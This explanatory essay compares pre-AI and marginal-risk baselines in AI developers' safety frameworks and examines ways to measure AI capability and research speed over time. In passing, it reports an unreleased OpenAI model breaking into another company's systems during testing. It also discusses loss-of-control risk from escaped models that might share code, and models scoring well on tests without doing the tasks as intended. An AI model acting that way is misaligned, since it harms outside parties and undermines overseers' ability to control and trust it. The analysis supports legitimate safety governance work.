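Small steps are also harder to detect. Testers would need about 2,100 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the sixth release's increase from 30% to 34%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the whole increase from 10% to 50%, they would need about 20 in each group. With 50 volunteers in each group, a model that raised the chance by twice the limit, from 30% to 40%, would produce a significant difference less than one time in five. So a developer that treats "no significant difference from the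 best existing model" as a pass will approve models that break its own rule.

A moving baseline doesn't have to let risk build up. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline moves too, but the allowance for added risk is zero. A zero allowance would have blocked the first release in the example, where the 40 points built up because the rule let every release add a little.

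### What the companies wrote into their frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

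These clauses were new. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nothing of the kind. Then, between October 2024 and April 2025, all six companies adopted wording that allowed for such comparisons. This is how they stood in October 2025:

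| Company | Date of framework | Role of other models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
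| Meta | February 2025 | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considered the help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considered the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Microsoft's baseline named open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it was clearly post-AI. Amazon's "existing tools" might or might not have included other AI models. This ambiguity fits Alaga and Chen's finding that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

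Meta's test seemed the most permissive. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the other could still enable it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test, but they describe a legal case with the same structure. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

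Google DeepMind's February 2025 version made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It had already removed that line in September, though it still argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has since changed its approach to competitors more fundamentally. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer made that commitment independently of what other developers did.

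Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

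The new promises about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
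| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under the old clause, weak safeguards at other developers could justify weaker ones at Anthropic. The new commitments demand the most from Anthropic when it has no close rivals or when its rivals are careful. They don't cover the case where a rival has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. In that case, Anthropic still has its own plans, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in situations the table doesn't cover, though it doesn't promise to.

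The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without disclosing it. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high total risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. In every case, Anthropic commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging significant risks even if its own share is small.

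Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons has a baseline that won't move as models improve. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For known weapons, the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the policy doesn't specify a baseline.

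Anthropic can use a fixed year as its baseline when deciding whether a model is dangerous, and competitors' current models when deciding whether to go ahead anyway. This is reasonable as long as the company reports both results.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a section on marginal risk since April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards because of a competitor, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released a model without comparable protection, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, share information to support its claim, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

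That last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it allows every company to lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. If safeguards normally stop 90% of dangerous requests and one developer lets its own fall to 50%, the others could fall to 51% without breaking this condition. Only the requirement about overall risk could then prevent them from doing so.

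In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements, which described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and its Astra model seemed close to the critical level for hacking ability.

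OpenAI was still applying the framework two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A post-AI baseline sets a stricter test for the first model to reach a new level of ability than for later ones, because the comparison shows the whole increase in risk from the first. Once people can use one model with Astra's abilities, a second adds little risk by this measure, even if its developer takes much less care.

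### The case for a post-AI baseline

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release will change. In the example, the eleventh model is 40 points above the starting year, so a limit of 20 points above the pre-AI baseline would block it. But amateurs already have a 50% chance of success with the tenth model. Blocking the eleventh would leave that chance unchanged and deprive people of the new model's other uses.

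The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea of marginal risk, and is the earliest work on AI that Williams and colleagues cite for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit such comparisons with open models when developers decide how to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether developers may use these comparisons when deciding on other safety measures.

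Biologists sometimes reason in the same way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. Williams and colleagues mention this parallel but point out that strict regulators oversee those laboratories.

A limit set against a pre-AI baseline can also saturate, like the fixed thresholds for marine heatwaves. Once the best models far exceed it, every new model that is at least as capable will too, so the limit no longer distinguishes a copy of an existing model from a much more capable one. Developers would then have to stop releasing advanced models or ignore the limit, and commercial pressure favours ignoring it.

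The case is weaker for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, because the developer can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Suppose the tenth model in the example is closed, and its developer blocks dangerous requests six months after the eleventh comes out. If the eleventh is an open-weight copy, it adds no risk on the day of its release, but it lets amateurs keep their 50% chance permanently. Without it, their chance would have fallen back to the 46% they had with the ninth model, or lower if other developers had also improved their safeguards.

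### Why a competitor makes a poor baseline

Even where the reasoning is sound, a company may not be able to apply it. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three judgements: that the other model has passed a danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

Developers struggle to assess dangerous capabilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can give equal protection. Competition also gives a company a reason to see its rivals as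 careless. Testing each other's models helps, but developers have rarely done it.

The third judgement depends on how the harm would happen. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining it with another. Suppose nine in ten would-be attackers use a famous model and one in ten use an obscure one. Attempts succeed 30% of the time with an unprotected model and 5% with a protected one. While only the obscure model is unprotected, 7.5% of attempts succeed. If the maker of the famous model also drops its safeguards, 30% succeed, which is four times as many, even though the dangerous capability was already available.

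The number of accidents grows with the number of users. If a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000, a company with 200 million users will seriously harm 2,000 people. If a second company with another 200 million users then removes its safeguards, it will harm 2,000 more, doubling the total even though its product is no more dangerous than its rival's.

The risk of losing control over AI systems could add up in a similar way. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second could double that probability. They add that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

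*Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post that attacks the idea of marginal risk, compares AI developers to a virus laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The risk this laboratory adds is only slightly smaller if other laboratories are careless too. If ten other laboratories independently run the same risk, the chance of at least one pandemic is 9.6% a month. Adding this one raises it to 10.5%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points.

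This changes when the individual risks are large. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed and proposed a case with three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe, the third developer's contribution is about 31 times smaller than the total:

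| Risk from each developer | Total from two developers | Total from three developers | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |
| 95% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 0.2 points |

The third developer adds less risk when everyone's risk is 80% than when it is 10%, because the other two will almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. The figures in the last column are correct, but someone who saw only that column would think the 80% world was safer than the 10% one. A post-AI baseline can therefore fail to trigger an alarm when the total risk is greatest, while a pre-AI baseline saturates and triggers one all the time.

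### How standards can slip

Safety standards could fall even if companies made all these judgements correctly. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly or gradually. In a sudden race to the bottom, one developer drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In a gradual decline, many companies each make a small, defensible reduction, and nobody notices the total. This is the same pattern as in the ten-release example, except that safeguards get weaker instead of models getting stronger.

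The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, raised the same concern in a June 2025 report on how its members set their danger thresholds. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help, but did not say what those practices should be.

There is no good evidence yet that risk creep has happened. The clauses allow companies to weaken their safeguards, but that does not show that any company has done so, and Anthropic replaced its clause within a year and a half. The danger these clauses create will grow as more models reach the thresholds, because other developers can cite those models to justify weakening their own safeguards.

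A post-AI baseline also treats other companies' releases as given, though one company's release can prompt another's. If the third model in the example leads a rival to release the fourth a year early, the third developer has added more than its own 4 points. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, acknowledges this effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that being ahead gives a company more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

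Amodei's defence of Anthropic uses another baseline, a world in which the company didn't exist. He says the company's purpose is to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be in that world. This comparison matters most when deciding whether to start or join an AI company, because it includes the effects on everyone else. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic in the way that testers can observe volunteers without access to a model.

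### One baseline for each question

A post-AI baseline is useful for judging whether a particular release adds risk, and a pre-AI baseline for measuring how much risk has accumulated. For the eleventh model in the example, the first gives 0 points and the second gives 40, and both figures are correct. It would be a mistake to treat the 0 as evidence that the world is safe, or the 40 as the harm that this one release would do.

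A developer that can publish only one figure should publish the one measured against the pre-AI baseline. If all developers use the same test and starting year, anyone can subtract one model's result from another's to find what the later model added, just as subtracting two anomalies from the same fixed period gives the change in temperature between two years. Calculating the total since the starting year from the increases between models is much less reliable, because the sum will be wrong if any developer left a model out or if the small measurement errors tend to go in the same direction.

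The pre-AI figure gets harder to obtain over time, because testers have to recreate the conditions of the starting year. They can stop the comparison group from using chatbots, but they can't remove what the volunteers have already learned from them. Results from the starting year would be better, if someone collected them and the test hasn't changed.

A developer also can't work out from the pre-AI figure what to do once the total is too high. Refusing to release the eleventh model would leave an amateur's chance of success at 50%. Lowering that chance would require stronger safeguards on the existing models, or defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, as well as to limit what each new model adds.

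No company can do that alone, because most of the models belong to others. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. On 30 November 2026, it acted alone and went further than its policy required, given its competitors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause doesn't cover development, and Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. The pause prevents Anthropic's next models from adding to the total, but the total can still rise as other companies release models.

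## Fixed reference points for AI capability and speed of progress

Developers can keep using a fixed baseline only if they can put old and new AI models on the same scale. Climate scientists have such a scale, since a degree Celsius is the same size as it was in 1850 even though thermometers have changed. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks that go out of date quickly.

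*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why benchmarks make a poor long-run record. Designers sometimes keep only the questions that the best models of the day get wrong. Such a test can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024). GPT-2 will fail nearly all of any test hard enough to challenge o1, and o1 will probably get a perfect score on a test easy enough for GPT-2 to pass some of it.

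AI companies have nevertheless written past rates of progress into their safety rules.

### Dangerous speeds defined by past years

Anthropic and OpenAI both watch for AI that speeds up AI research, because better models could help build still better ones. To define a dangerous acceleration, they need a normal speed of progress to compare it with.

Anthropic's policy of March 2025 used the period from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline for the normal speed of progress. It measured progress in effective training compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this grew about 35-fold a year on average. The policy's threshold was two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 = 1,225).

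Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, kept the dates. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once a model could deliver in one year the progress that had taken two at the 2018–2024 pace. Version 3.1 dropped the dates less than six weeks later. Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities. Twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress, but Anthropic could have clarified the wording without removing the years.

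The comparison changed again in July. These are the three versions, applied to an invented case. The average speed of progress in 2018–2024 is 1.0, the fastest long spell before AI contributed much to research ran at 1.3, and progress today would run at only 0.6 without AI's help, perhaps because computer chips are scarce:

| Version | What progress has to double | Speed needed | Crossed at 1.5? | Crossed at 2.2? |
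|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The 2018–2024 average | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The speed expected without significant help from AI | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Both that speed and the fastest extended speed seen without such help | 2.6 | No | No |

Anthropic uses "extended" to mean over at least three generations of models. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require that much of the doubling plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic has a separate test that doesn't involve speed, which is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

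Anthropic made the July change because of cases like the middle row at a speed of 1.5. In such a case, AI might be the only reason progress hasn't slowed down, so the overall pace could stay steady instead of running away. Anthropic doesn't want to count this because the threshold is meant for the start of a runaway. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the constraint on progress could ease later, when more chips arrive, and by then the AI that does the research would already be in place.

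The new threshold is also at least as hard to reach as the dated one, if Anthropic measures both in the same way. It requires doubling the rate of the fastest long spell of progress instead of the average rate, and the fastest spell can't have been slower than the average.

Removing the dates made the threshold harder for outsiders to check. Nobody can observe how fast AI would be progressing without AI's help. The fastest past speed is at least on record, and it should be fixed by now, because years in which AI contributes significantly don't count. But the policy doesn't name the last year that does count. If Anthropic decided that AI's help became significant only in 2026, fast progress in 2025 would raise the threshold.

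OpenAI still uses 2024 as a fixed reference point. Version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, is still current and has two thresholds for self-improvement that refer to that year. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. OpenAI's example is completing a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the original took about twenty. But OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the 2024 comparison may not last either.

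The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure the Critical speed, because OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months". It also argues that the threshold is too permissive, since if "several months" means six, OpenAI would have gone through two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it. OpenAI's framework also counts a superhuman research agent as Critical, which is supposed to give earlier warning. The measurement objection is more serious, because a fixed reference year is of little use without a way to measure progress in that year.

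### Why the comparison years have to stay fixed

Suppose that progress speeds up by 20% every year. The speed is 1.2 times that of a fixed starting year after one year, 1.44 times after two and 2.07 times after four, so it crosses a threshold of double the starting speed in the fourth year. But it is always 1.2 times the speed of the year before and 1.42 times the average of the three years before. A company that used either rolling comparison would never find that the speed had doubled, even after progress had become ten times as fast.

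With the three-year average, progress would have to speed up by about 45% a year to cross the threshold. Comparing temperature with a rolling climate normal measures how fast the temperature is rising. Similarly, comparing the speed of progress with a rolling average measures only how quickly that speed is changing.

Fixing the reference years doesn't help if something else slows progress. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold while it worked on safeguards. Such a pause lowers the measured speed of progress without making the models less able to do research. A threshold based on speed should therefore come with a direct test of what the models can do, as it does at both companies.

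### What the companies can measure so far

Neither company has cleanly measured its own acceleration. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

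By August, Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the doubling, but it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Webull reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster and that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. At least one test, of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, still separated them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased model.

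According to a figure OpenAI published, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Total effort was therefore about four times the human labour alone, but research may have sped up by less, because the agents may have been doing less important work or waiting for the same scarce computers as human researchers.

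Anthropic has one record with a natural reference period. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines of code each engineer added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. Those four flat years make a good baseline, much as 1951–1980 does for temperature. But lines of code are a poor measure, since an AI can write a long program where a short one would do.

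### Measuring models in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a scale that covers both old and new models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

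METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
2. Run the model on every task several times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

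In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The real curve also has a parameter for how steeply it falls.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, so METR can add longer tasks without discarding the old ones. On the original 170 tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. However, almost all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of valuable work.

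In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or repaired others that were confusing or easy to cheat on. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the figures changed somewhat. For models since 2023, the new doubling time was about 131 days, roughly 20% faster than the earlier estimate. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the change in measurement, just as the IPCC raised its estimate of past warming by about 0.1 °C without any extra warming. METR still shows both versions of the series, so readers can distinguish the effect of the revision from progress in the models.

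The choice of comparison years also matters to a rule like Anthropic's. The trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, is about 1.6 times as fast as the older trend, with a doubling time of seven months. Progress would count as twice as fast as the older trend at one doubling every three and a half months, but it would have to reach one every 65 days to count as twice as fast as the trend since 2023.

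The scale is least reliable at the top, where there are few tasks. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take a person 16 hours, that a model solves 15 of them, and that the simple curve is fitted to these tasks alone. The horizon is then 15 hours. If the model solves three more, the horizon rises to 22 hours, an increase equal to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. With the original 14 long tasks, one extra success could have had nearly as large an effect, raising the horizon from 16 to 21 hours. The real calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the result more stable.

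The blog post *How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that a new model is almost guaranteed to continue the trend if it solves one more task. This claim is too strong for the larger set, but a developer could still change the result by training its models on similar tasks. The roughly 230 tasks fall into only about 80 families of similar problems, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). They therefore carry less information than 230 unrelated tasks would, much as 150 summer days carry less when hot days tend to follow one another.

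In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The scale had begun to saturate, so it is of little use for measuring how far the strongest models of late 2026 have moved beyond 16 hours.

This is a problem for the proposal in *OpenAI's red line* to halt development when the time horizon passes two months. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than twenty times METR's limit. Timing one person on each of 31 tasks of that length would take over five years of labour. Starting now would be sensible because, at 131 days per doubling, models' time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 350 in about nineteen months.

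### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test saturates, researchers need to run some of the same models on its successor before they retire it. Otherwise they have two records with no way to join them. Here are four invented models, with the share of questions each gets right:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | not run |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 36% |
| D | not run | 70% |

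Researchers can use B and C, which took both tests, to link them by turning each score into odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. B's odds are 4 on the old test and 0.25 on the new one, and C's are 9 and about 0.56. Both models' odds are 16 times as high on the old test, so D's odds of 2.33 on the new test are equivalent to about 37 on the old one, or a score of 97%. Without B and C, someone comparing A's 60% with D's 70% might conclude that D is only slightly better.

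The link shows a larger improvement from C to D than from B to C, which the old test alone would have hidden. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25 from B to C and by a factor of more than 4 from C to D, but the score rises by 10 points and then by only 7, which looks like a slowdown. Near a test's ceiling, even a large improvement adds only a few points.

Researchers have to link the old test to the new one while the old one still works, just as a weather service runs an old thermometer beside its replacement for a while. When scores are near the maximum, a rise from 99% to 99.5% doubles the odds of a correct answer, but half a percentage point can easily be luck. Researchers also need access to the old models, which companies withdraw. The link also fails if a developer has trained one of the models that took both tests on questions like those in the new test, because that model will make the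 new test look easier than it is. This problem doesn't arise with thermometers, but using several models from different companies makes it easier to spot.

Epoch AI, a research group, applies this idea to many benchmarks at once in its Capabilities Index. The index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the scores. It can then place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them through other models.

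Only differences in ability affect the scores, so an index like this has no natural zero or unit, and its designers have to set both by assigning fixed values to chosen models. Changing these anchors changes every number but not the order of the models, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Adding a new benchmark is different because all the estimates depend on one another, so new results can change the ability assigned to a model that nobody has retested. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give its version.

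### Predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure has no pass mark. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements, which helps competitors see where the company stands.

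Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is closer to a thermometer than any test of tasks is. Researchers can run a model from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same text and get a meaningful score for each. The text has to stay secret, or developers could train on it, and the scores have to use the same unit of text. Perplexity also measures only the result of the first stage of training. Developers then train models to reason and use tools, which can make them far more capable, and more dangerous, without improving their predictions of ordinary text.

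Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. The article also quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for controlling the pace of development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Perplexity can extend the record, but it can't yet be used to set a threshold because nobody has shown how much danger a given perplexity implies.

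### When people stop working without AI

METR's scale depends on how long tasks take people, and comparisons with a pre-AI baseline depend on what people can do unaided. Both get harder to measure as AI spreads. METR had this problem in its studies of software developers, which randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. By early 2026, some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

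Estimates based only on the people and tasks that remain are biased. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 35%. If developers submit only the tasks they don't mind doing unaided, and those are the ones where AI helps little, the study will find a saving of 10%. As AI becomes more useful, developers will hold back more tasks, so the measured benefit could fall while the real one rises.

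Human baselines were weak even before this. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them in AI evaluations and found widespread shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them. METR thinks its own baseline times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because its contractors are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but come to each task with little context.

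The temperature record of the 1850s has large gaps, but its surviving readings still describe that decade, and researchers can correct those in an old ship's log for the effect of sunshine on the deck. If nobody recorded how fast programmers worked before they used chatbots, researchers can't take that measurement now. Records from before 2025 of how long particular jobs took are therefore worth keeping, even if they weren't collected for research. OpenAI needs such records for its High threshold, because it won't be able to recreate its researchers' 2024 baseline in 2027.

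A baseline of current human ability would avoid the recruitment problem, but it would move over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that these limits would change as human capabilities grow, and that OpenAI hasn't yet set an exact threshold.

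The limit depends on whether "human capabilities" includes the help people get from AI. Suppose it does, that the limit is three times what an expert can do in a day, and that AI doubles an expert's output every year. After five years, the limit would allow a model that does 96 times as much as an expert could at the start. That might be acceptable if people's ability to supervise AI had grown just as fast, just as a heatwave baseline can move with a species that adapts. It would be dangerous if AI had made people more productive without making them better at noticing when a model misbehaves.

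### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate scientists disagree about whether to measure air or water temperature at sea, but the two give estimates of global warming within about 10% of each other. AI capability has no comparable single, agreed measure. A model can improve greatly at programming and hardly at all at laboratory work, and neither its time horizon nor its perplexity would show which skill had improved. A threshold for biological weapons therefore needs a test of biological skill, regardless of how the model scores on a general scale.

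Developers can also change their models to score well on a test, whereas the choice of thermometer doesn't affect the atmosphere. METR checks its runs for models that score highly without doing the task as intended. Reviewers need checks like this, and some secret test questions, before they can trust a long record of AI test scores.

The risk from a model also depends on defences, which change over time. A model that can find hidden flaws in software is most dangerous when few defenders have anything similar, and does less harm once they have used such models to repair their systems. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Capability and risk need separate records, because a fixed capability scale would show no change in the attacking model even though the risk from it had fallen. Risk can also rise if attackers get better tools while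 defences stay the same.

AI capability is changing too fast for thirty-year averages. The time horizon record covers only about seven years, and at one doubling every 131 days, thirty years would contain 84 doublings. Even a one-year average would mix models whose horizons differ by up to a factor of seven. It makes more sense to tie a baseline to a particular model or month, and to replace a test when the best models approach its ceiling instead of on a fixed schedule.

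The climate agencies' record-keeping practices transfer to AI much better than their choice of periods. METR already follows several of these practices. It gives each series a version number, logs corrections, and re-estimates old models when it changes the tasks. AI companies could do the same with their thresholds by naming the comparison years, stating the measured rate for those years, and reporting results against the old definition for a while after they adopt a new one. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online, mostly with the changes marked, so outsiders can see that the policy no longer mentions the years 2018–2024. It hasn't published how its current rate of progress compares with the rate in those years.
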